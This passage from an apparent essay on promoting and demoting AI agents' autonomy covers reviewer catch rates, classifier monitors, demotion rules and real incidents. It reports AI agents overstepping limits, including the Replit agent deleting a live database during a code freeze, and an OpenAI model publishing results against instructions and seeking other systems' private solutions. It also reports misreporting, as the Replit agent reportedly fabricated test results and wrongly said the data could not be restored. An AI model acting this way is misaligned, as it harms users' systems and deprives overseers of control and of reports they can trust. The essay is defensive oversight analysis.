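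Requiring the correction rate to fall doesn't help, and may make things worse. If the agent still gets 10% of its outputs wrong but the share of errors its reviewers catch drops from 17% to 5%, as it did for Anthropic's testers, corrections fall from 1.7% of outputs to 0.5%, and the agent appears to have improved by more than two-thirds.

Weber and Taneja recognize this danger and say that a team should monitor how engaged its reviewers are. But their promotion formula has no term for engagement, so it affects the decision only if the person who signs off thinks to ask about it. GitLab suggests tracking how often people accept an agent's output before widening its autonomy, but also warns that a checkpoint nobody really uses is worse than none because it creates false confidence. That warning is fair when the review is used as evidence for promotion, but it is too harsh on weak review as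 a safeguard, since catching 30 mistakes in 100 is better than catching none.

### Planting errors to measure the catch rate

Weber and Taneja recommend periodic seeded checks, in which a team deliberately gives reviewers some faulty outputs to see whether they object. They don't describe a procedure, but a team that upgrades libraries could do it like this:

1. An engineer takes a correct upgrade and adds a mistake of a kind the agent has really made, such as leaving an old call to `glob.sync` in a file that the tests don't cover.
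2. Software puts the faulty upgrade in the review queue under the agent's name and prevents anyone from merging it.
3. The software records whether the reviewer objects, and then tells the reviewer about the mistake.
4. The team divides the correction rate on the agent's real work by the catch rate on the planted mistakes.

If reviewers catch 30% of the planted mistakes and correct 3% of real outputs, the estimated error rate is 10% (0.03 / 0.3), and the agent no longer passes.

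A handful of planted mistakes gives only a rough estimate of the agent's error rate. If reviewers catch six out of 20, their catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 54%, which puts the agent's error rate between 5.5% and 25%. If they catch 60 out of 200, the range for the agent's error rate narrows to about 8% to 13%. Reviewing 200 planted mistakes takes a lot of time, so the method makes most sense for an action class with thousands of outputs, or for a group of similar classes with the same reviewers.

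The planted mistakes must also be about as hard to notice as the real ones. Anthropic's dangerous command was meant to be obvious, and real mistakes in code are often subtler. If a team plants only obvious mistakes, it will overestimate the share of real mistakes it catches and so underestimate how many the agent makes.

There is less evidence that planted mistakes improve vigilance than that they measure it. Anthropic's study planted only one command per tester, so it couldn't show whether people became more careful afterwards. Airport screening machines do something similar by inserting images of fake weapons among the real bags. In laboratory searches, Wolfe and colleagues (2007) found that short bursts of practice, with frequent targets and full feedback, helped people miss fewer targets when these became rare again. This supports holding an occasional session with many planted mistakes,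 and giving the answers afterwards, rather than planting one mistake a month. But the volunteers were searching pictures, which is rather different from reading a code change for a faulty assumption.

### A second reviewer who hasn't seen the first decision

A team can estimate how many errors it missed, without planting any, if two people review the same outputs independently. In the earlier example, reviewers A and B each catch 30 of the 100 errors. If they notice errors independently, they will have nine in common. B therefore caught nine of A's 30, or 30%, which suggests that B catches 30% of all errors. Since B found 30, there must be about 100 in total (30 × 30 / 9). Biologists use the same calculation to estimate how many fish are in a lake, by marking some and counting the marked ones in a second catch.

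The estimate is too low when both reviewers miss the same mistakes. Suppose half of the 100 mistakes are easy and each reviewer catches 60% of those, but neither notices any of the other half. Each reviewer still finds 30, but they have 18 in common, so the estimate is 50 mistakes (30 × 30 / 18). That is an error rate of 5%, just low enough for the agent to pass. Planting mistakes avoids this problem if some of them are hard to notice.

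The second reviewer shouldn't see the first one's decision, since people who share a task may rely on each other. Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000) compared two-person crews with individuals in a simulated cockpit. The crews were as likely as individuals to miss events the automation failed to report, and to follow its advice when other instruments contradicted it. Adding a second approver who clicks "approve" after the first may therefore achieve very little.

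A second reviewer can also be a model. Claude Code's auto mode sends risky actions to a classifier model that decides whether to block each one. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision. When Anthropic included the explanations and tool outputs, the classifier did worse on a set of actions in which agents had overstepped their instructions.

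In the tester study, the classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%), including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers stopped only six that the classifier had allowed, so adding their review to the classifier would have raised the catch rate by about half a percentage point.

The classifier did slightly worse on real mistakes. In Anthropic's earlier tests, it missed 17% of 52 cases in which agents had overstepped, usually because it detected the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Like other model judges, the classifier may miss the same errors as the agent, so its approvals need checking against planted errors, as an engineer's do.

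### Checks on later outcomes

Some missed mistakes come to light after approval. An approved upgrade may cause an outage, or another engineer may have to reverse it a month later. If a team links these events to the original approvals, it can correct the agent's record. If 40 of the 70 missed errors in the example are found within 60 days, the recorded error rate rises from 3% to 7%, and the agent fails the 5% bar it had passed.

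This doesn't depend on how alert the reviewers were, which is its main advantage. However, it delays promotion by 60 days, and 30 errors remain hidden. Engineers also reverse changes for reasons unrelated to quality, so somebody has to look at each reversal.

Anthropic used a version of this method to compare people's approvals with auto mode. It had a model grade the harm done in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This shows that actions people had approved could turn out badly, which a count of approvals would have missed. The gap doesn't prove that auto mode prevented the harm, because users chose their own mode and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work.

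### Limits on how much people review

If engineers' attention wears out, a team can give them less to attend to. There is reasonably good evidence that this helps people notice problems. The volunteers in the airplane simulator watched the gauges much better when they had nothing else to do, and Anthropic's testers caught more when they had seen fewer requests. But nobody seems to have tested whether a cap on approvals makes an agent's correction rate more accurate.

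A cap is also difficult to keep to when agents produce more work. In JetBrains' survey, 58% of developers said they needed more time to review AI output. According to @IT, DORA's 2026 report on the returns from AI lists the extra checking as one reason productivity can fall at first. Teams that add agents without adding review time will probably get faster approvals and a lower correction rate, which they could easily mistake for progress.

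Users are already reducing the number of approval requests themselves. In June 2026, Anthropic found that 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some shell commands run without approval, and most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. About a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off entirely.

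A more careful approach is to let ordinary code approve harmless actions, such as reading files or editing inside an isolated copy of the project, and have people review the rest. If 90 of an engineer's 100 daily requests are of this kind, the engineer has time to read the other ten properly. But fewer requests alone won't make people reliable. Even early in a session, Anthropic's testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands.

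## Whether demotion rules act in time

If reviewers miss most of an agent's mistakes, a team will sometimes promote an agent that doesn't deserve it. Other agents deserve their promotion but later get worse. Progressive autonomy relies on demotion in both cases. Most promotion schemes are designed so that an agent gains autonomy slowly, based on a long record, and loses it quickly, usually without waiting for a person to decide.

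The usual reason for this asymmetry is that a wrong demotion only wastes some review time, while a late one lets mistakes reach live systems. That makes the case for fast demotion strongest where mistakes are expensive. Suppose, as in the earlier library example, that a review costs $15 and catches 80% of mistakes, and that each mistake costs $500. Reviewing 100 upgrades from an agent that errs 1% of the time costs about $1,100 more than it saves. Skipping 100 reviews for an agent that errs 5% of the time costs only about $500 more than it saves. If each mistake costs $5,000, the net loss from skipping those reviews rises to $18,500, and even the better agent is worth reviewing.

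### What triggers a demotion

In the Digital Apprentice scheme, software demotes a skill when either the correction rate or the measured novelty of the current work exceeds its limit. The novelty limit is useful because it can trigger a demotion before the agent has made any mistakes. Weber and Taneja give no value for either limit. To regain its level, the agent must meet the promotion formula again and get a new human sign-off.

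The correction rate is a weak trigger for demotion at the top level, though, because nobody reviews most outputs there. Unless the team audits a sample, the rate will tend to fall after promotion regardless of how well the agent performs.

Azure's agents have *circuit breakers*. If the failure rate for one category of incident passes a threshold within a set period, software lowers the agent's level for that category. If failures rise sharply across all categories, the whole system can fall back to advisory mode, in which agents suggest repairs and people carry them out. Repeated human overrides also trigger a review. Malik doesn't publish the thresholds.

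The two breakers catch different problems. Suppose agents handle 40 categories with ten incidents a month in each, and normally fail 1% of the time. A bad model update raises that to 5% in every category. Each category then averages one failure every two months, which is too few to trip its own breaker, but the overall count rises from four a month to 20. If instead half the repairs fail in a single category, the overall count rises only from four to about nine, while five failures out of ten in that category are much easier to notice.

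AWS's scheme demotes an agent immediately if its safety figure falls below the minimum or if software detects a prompt injection. Software also reinstalls the last version of the agent that passed its tests. The injection trigger is cautious, but it responds to what somebody sent the agent rather than to what the agent did, so an outsider who can send the agent documents could presumably get it demoted at will.

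Demotion for ordinary poor work is much slower under AWS's rules. The five-point gap that stops an agent from flipping between tiers also delays demotion for one that is getting worse. If failures lower only the accuracy part of the score, an agent that entered the top tier at 96 would move down at 91, when it had failed ten more of its last 50 tasks than when it entered. Those ten failures would lower its accuracy by 20 points, and accuracy counts for 25% of the score, so the score would fall by five points.

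AWS also mixes a small share of invented tasks into live traffic and checks whether the agent uses the expected tools in the expected order. This gives teams evidence that doesn't depend on reviewers, as long as the agent can't tell the invented tasks from real ones.

A demotion also has to cover actions that are already waiting to run. Shajari's numbered sets of permissions stop these actions only if the software checks the number just before each one takes effect.

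### False alarms and missed declines

Suppose a team reviews an agent's actions in blocks of 100 and demotes the agent if a block contains four or more errors. About 2% of blocks will reach that threshold by chance if the agent's true error rate is 1%, and about 74% will reach it if the rate has risen to 5%. The table compares this rule with a stricter and a looser one, using the binomial distribution and assuming independent errors.

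| Errors in 100 that trigger demotion | Chance of demoting an agent with 1% errors | Chance of catching an agent with 5% errors | Average errors before the second agent is caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 26% | 96% | 5 |
| 4 | 2% | 74% | 7 |
| 6 | 0.05% | 38% | 13 |

The last column is the average number of blocks needed (1 / 0.74, or about 1.35, in the middle row) multiplied by the five errors in a typical block. The strictest rule prevents only about two more errors than the middle one, and it demotes the good agent about once every four blocks. Even at a 2% false alarm rate, a team with 40 action classes that each complete a block every month would wrongly demote about three of them every four months.

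The team could instead check the last 100 actions after every action, as Weber and Taneja allow for monitoring. That would catch the agent with 5% errors after it made little more than four errors. But the good agent would be demoted by chance about once every 2,100 actions, compared with once every 5,400 with separate blocks of 100, because the software would check many more sets of 100 actions for four errors.

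All of this assumes that somebody notices each error at once. If the team audits one action in ten, a block of 100 audited actions covers 1,000 actions in total. The declining agent would make about 67 errors before its demotion, and the auditors would see only seven of them. Delay also adds errors. If errors take 30 days to come to light and the agent performs 20 actions a day, it will perform another 600 actions, and make about 30 more errors, before the team learns of the error that triggers demotion.

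Demoting an agent to human approval also prevents only the mistakes that reviewers catch. If reviewers catch 30% of errors, as in the earlier example, and the agent has a 5% error rate, 3.5% of the actions it proposes will be wrong and still be approved.

### Sharp drops and slow declines

Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*, simulated a rule that demotes an agent when its condition suddenly worsens. Their Trust-Responsive Authorization Policy (TRAP) gives the agent a readiness score at regular intervals:

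g = 0.5T + 0.3S − 0.2R

T stands for trust, S for the stability of the agent's operation and R for the risk of the current situation, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The score corresponds to one of six levels of authority, numbered 0 to 5, with boundaries at 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65 and 0.80. At each interval, the software goes through these steps:

1. If the score has fallen by more than 0.10 since the last interval, the agent drops immediately to the level that its new score supports, unless it is already lower.
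2. Otherwise, if the score is at least 0.05 above the top of the agent's current level, the software adds one to a count. When the count reaches three in a row, the agent moves up one level.
3. Otherwise, the level stays the same and the count returns to zero.

Shihab and colleagues compared TRAP with a symmetric rule, which moves the agent up or down one level at a time and requires three readings in a row before each move. They ran both on the same 100 synthetic records of 100 intervals each. In every record, the agent's condition is stable until interval 40, when it gets worse, and starts to recover at interval 60.

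When the decline came all at once, TRAP cut the agent's authority in the same interval. The symmetric rule made its first cut two intervals later and then lowered authority one level at a time. As a result, the agent had more authority than its score supported for an average of about ten of the 20 intervals under the symmetric rule, compared with less than one under TRAP.

The researchers then spread the same total decline over several intervals. The table shows how many of the 20 intervals the agent spent with too much authority.

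| How the decline arrived | TRAP | Symmetric rule | No demotion at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 0.8 | 9.8 | 19.9 |
| Over 5 intervals | 18.9 | 10.1 | 19.1 |
| Over 10 intervals | 18.2 | 10.3 | 17.9 |
| Over 20 intervals | 15.9 | 9.9 | 15.4 |

TRAP was about as good as having no demotion rule when the decline was gradual. It demotes an agent only when the score falls by more than 0.10 in one interval, however low the score already is. For example, an agent with a score of 0.52 belongs at level 3. If the score falls by 0.015 at each of 20 intervals, it ends at 0.22, which supports only level 1. No single fall comes close to 0.10, so the agent stays at level 3 throughout. (The figures are lower for the longest decline because the score takes longer to fall below the boundary, so the agent deserves its level for more of the time.)

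An agent can decline suddenly after a bad model update, or gradually as its work gets harder. In the earlier example of gradual decline, the share of hard tasks grew by two percentage points a month.

Shihab and colleagues are cautious about what the simulation can show because its trust, stability and risk figures are random numbers, no real agent took part, and the levels carry no actual permissions. They also measure excess authority against the same readiness score that drives both rules, so the results don't measure how much harm either rule would prevent. But better data wouldn't remove the weakness with slow declines, which follows from the steps themselves.

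The other schemes mostly avoid this problem because they compare the agent with a fixed limit. Azure's overall breaker may be an exception, since it responds to a "spike" in failures. If a team defines a spike as a jump from last week's rate, a slow enough decline will never trip the breaker.

### Adding up small signs

Shihab and colleagues suggest giving TRAP a second trigger that depends on how low the score is, but they haven't tested one. Another option is a *cumulative-sum test*, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954 for inspecting factory output. It adds up small signs of trouble over time, so a decline that looks like chance at each check eventually becomes obvious.

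Suppose a team wants to tell an error rate of 5% from one of 1%. An error is five times as likely at the higher rate (0.05 / 0.01), while a correct action is only slightly less likely (0.95 / 0.99). Taking logarithms turns these ratios into amounts to add and subtract, and one error carries as much weight as about 39 correct actions. The test can therefore be very simple:

- The agent starts with zero points.
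- Each error adds 39 points.
- Each correct action takes away one point, but the total never goes below zero.
- The team demotes the agent when the total reaches 110.

Over a typical 100 actions, an agent with a 1% error rate gains 39 points for its one error and loses up to 99 for its correct actions, so its total keeps returning to zero. An agent with a 5% error rate gains 195 points and loses 95. The total starts to drift upwards once the error rate passes 2.5%, whether the rate rose over a day or a year.

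With a limit of 110, this test would wrongly demote the good agent about once every 6,200 actions. It would catch the agent with 5% errors after about 98 actions, five of them wrong. The rule of four errors in a block of 100 would take about 135 actions, seven of them wrong, and gives false alarms slightly more often. Both methods take about 700 actions to catch an agent whose error rate has risen only to 2%. Overall, the cumulative sum is modestly better than a fixed block and far better than a rule like TRAP's.

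The same method works on a readiness score. The team records the score at promotion, ignores shortfalls of up to 0.03 and adds up anything beyond that. In the example where the agent's score falls by 0.015 at each interval, the total passes 0.10 at the sixth interval if there is no random variation. Each new score has to be compared with the score at promotion. If software updates that baseline every week to match the agent's recent performance, the slow decline goes undetected again.

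### A freeze that was only an instruction

The Replit coding agent deleted a live database in July 2025 while the investor Jason Lemkin was using it to build an application. AI Incident Database's *Replit* reports that the agent deleted the database during a code freeze, after repeated instructions to make no changes, and that it also reportedly fabricated test results and data.

A code freeze is a kind of demotion because it temporarily takes away permission to change anything. Lemkin's freeze failed because it existed only as instructions to the agent, which still had access to delete the data. In AWS's scheme, software outside the agent would have blocked the command.

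Counting errors wouldn't have helped, because the deletion was a single action. A rule that demotes an agent only after four errors in 100 would have let this one carry on afterwards. The agent told Lemkin that the data couldn't be restored, but he recovered it manually (Fortune, 2025). A team should therefore be slow to rely on an agent's own account of the damage when deciding what to do next.

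Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. The Stack reports that the company began separating development databases from live ones, which he said would prevent such deletions "categorically". It also improved its rollback system and added a mode in which the agent can only plan. Replit made these changes on the evidence of one serious failure, and it didn't describe any record that would let an agent regain its old access. It had replaced an instruction with a fixed limit, which seems right because a development agent never needed to delete live data.

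### How Cruise lost its permits

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) licenses driverless cars in stages, and in 2023 it had to demote Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mainly by General Motors. That August, days after another regulator had approved round-the-clock paid service, Cruise's cars blocked emergency crews and froze at intersections, and one collided with a firetruck. Fortune's *San Francisco orders Cruise to cut robotaxi fleet by half* (2023) reports that the DMV then ordered the company to run no more than 50 cars by day and 150 at night while it investigated. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) calls the reduction voluntary, because the DMV's only formal options at the time were to do nothing or to suspend or revoke a permit.

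Halving the fleet roughly halves the chances for an accident, but each remaining car has as much autonomy as before. On October 2, the driver of another car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked and stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath, traveling about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour.

The DMV met Cruise the next day. According to the suspension order (California DMV, 2023), the video it saw at that meeting ended at the first stop, and Cruise didn't mention that the car had moved again. The DMV learned of the second movement from another agency, received the full video on October 13 and suspended Cruise on October 24. The demotion came 22 days after the crash, and the DMV didn't have the full video for the first 11 of those days. An automatic rule would have been no faster with the same incomplete information.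 Teams that rely on logs from an agent, or from the company that sells it, could have the same problem.

The California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) gives two main reasons for the suspension: the cars weren't safe for the public, and Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The DMV suspended the permits for driverless testing and for public service but let Cruise keep its permit for testing with a safety driver. It set no end date, and Cruise could regain the suspended permits only by showing that it had corrected the problems.

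Cruise never got that far. Bloomberg (2024) reported that Cruise planned to return to California roads that fall with at most five cars, each with a test driver. In December, GM (2024) announced that it would stop funding robotaxi development. Pony.ai had an easier return after one of its test cars hit a road divider in 2021. The DMV revoked its driverless permit, and investigators traced the crash to small rounding differences that the software had mistaken for a location error. The company fixed the code, and by late 2022 it was allowed back with a safety driver. A fault with a known cause in a few lines of code is much easier to correct convincingly than a general weakness in handling accidents.

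California has since made its demotions more gradual. Under rules adopted in April 2026, the DMV can restrict a company's fleet size, locations, operating hours, speed and weather conditions, or require a person in the car, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). To have a restriction lifted, a company submits data on how it has dealt with the problem. Smaller penalties may lead a regulator to act earlier, because it no longer has to choose between stopping a company's whole business and doing nothing.

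### How OpenAI restored a model's access

The closest published example of a full demotion and return involves an OpenAI model built to work alone for very long periods. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that staff were using the model under monitoring when it began doing things the company's tests hadn't predicted. In one case it published results on a public website, as the benchmark it was working on called for, although its instructions were to post them only on an internal channel. In another, it tried to get other systems' private solutions to a problem. OpenAI paused all internal use of the model.

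The evidence was a handful of serious incidents rather than an error rate. Many of the steps looked acceptable on their own, and only the whole sequence showed that the model was working towards something its users wouldn't have approved. A trigger that marks each action right or wrong could miss this kind of failure.

OpenAI turned the incidents into new tests and trained the model to keep following its instructions during long tasks. It also built a monitor that checks the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session until the user has reviewed it. Engineers then tested the new safeguards by putting the model back into a small set of the situations where it had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low severity. It restored limited access and, in the several weeks from then to July 20, saw no serious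 attempt to get around the safeguards.

This is a better basis for restoring autonomy than a new run of clean actions, because it tests whether the faults that caused the demotion are still there. The FAA similarly requires manufacturers to correct the cause of each engine shutdown. But OpenAI gives no numbers, and it judged the severity of the misses itself. It also notes that a model may not attempt the same thing when a situation is repeated, so some of the improvement could be luck.

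### What a demotion can't undo

OpenAI quickly withdrew the results its model had published, but other people had already read them. At least six later record-setting entries in the same public competition cite that submission. This did little harm because the result was a useful technique for training small models. If the model had published a password or a customer's medical records, pausing it the next day would not have undone the disclosure either.

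A demotion limits only what an agent does next, so a rule that waits for four errors allows at least four to happen. Even a short delay matters when the agent is fast. An agent that sorts 10,000 support tickets a day handles about 70 in the ten minutes an engineer might take to read an alert and respond. Demotion is therefore a reasonable main safeguard against mistakes that a team can tolerate several times. For other mistakes, it can only supplement measures that work beforehand, such as approval gates and limits on blast radius, or rollback where the action can be undone.

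### Handing the work back

When a team demotes an agent far enough, people have to do the work again. By then they may be out of practice, or may never have learned it. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial control rooms, described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She argued that experienced operators who spend years watching an automatic system may lose the skills to run it manually. They also have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal. The first operators of automated plants could draw on their experience of running them manually, but their successors would have none.

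Workload can be as much of a problem as skill. Suppose a network has 400 routine incidents a month and agents resolve 90% of them. Engineers handle the other 40, which take two hours each, or about half of one person's time. If the overall breaker trips and the agents go back to giving advice, engineers must carry out all 400 repairs, which would take five people. The agents' suggestions may save some time, but engineers have less reason to rely on them when the breaker has tripped over doubts about the agents' judgment.

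Malik sees the change in engineers' work as a benefit because it gives them time to work on new kinds of failure and improve the system. The Azure system also stores senior engineers' knowledge as written procedures, so it isn't lost when they leave. These procedures help, but reading how to drain a router during an outage doesn't replace recent practice at doing it.

Bainbridge suggested giving operators regular time at the controls or practice on a simulator, though she noted that nobody can simulate a fault that hasn't been imagined. A team with 12 engineers could reserve one routine repair a month for each of them, which would use 3% of the 400 incidents. It could also switch the agents to advisory mode for a day every few months and measure how long repairs take. A team that can't keep up with repairs that day depends on the agent too much to demote it, and will be tempted to raise the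 breaker's threshold instead.
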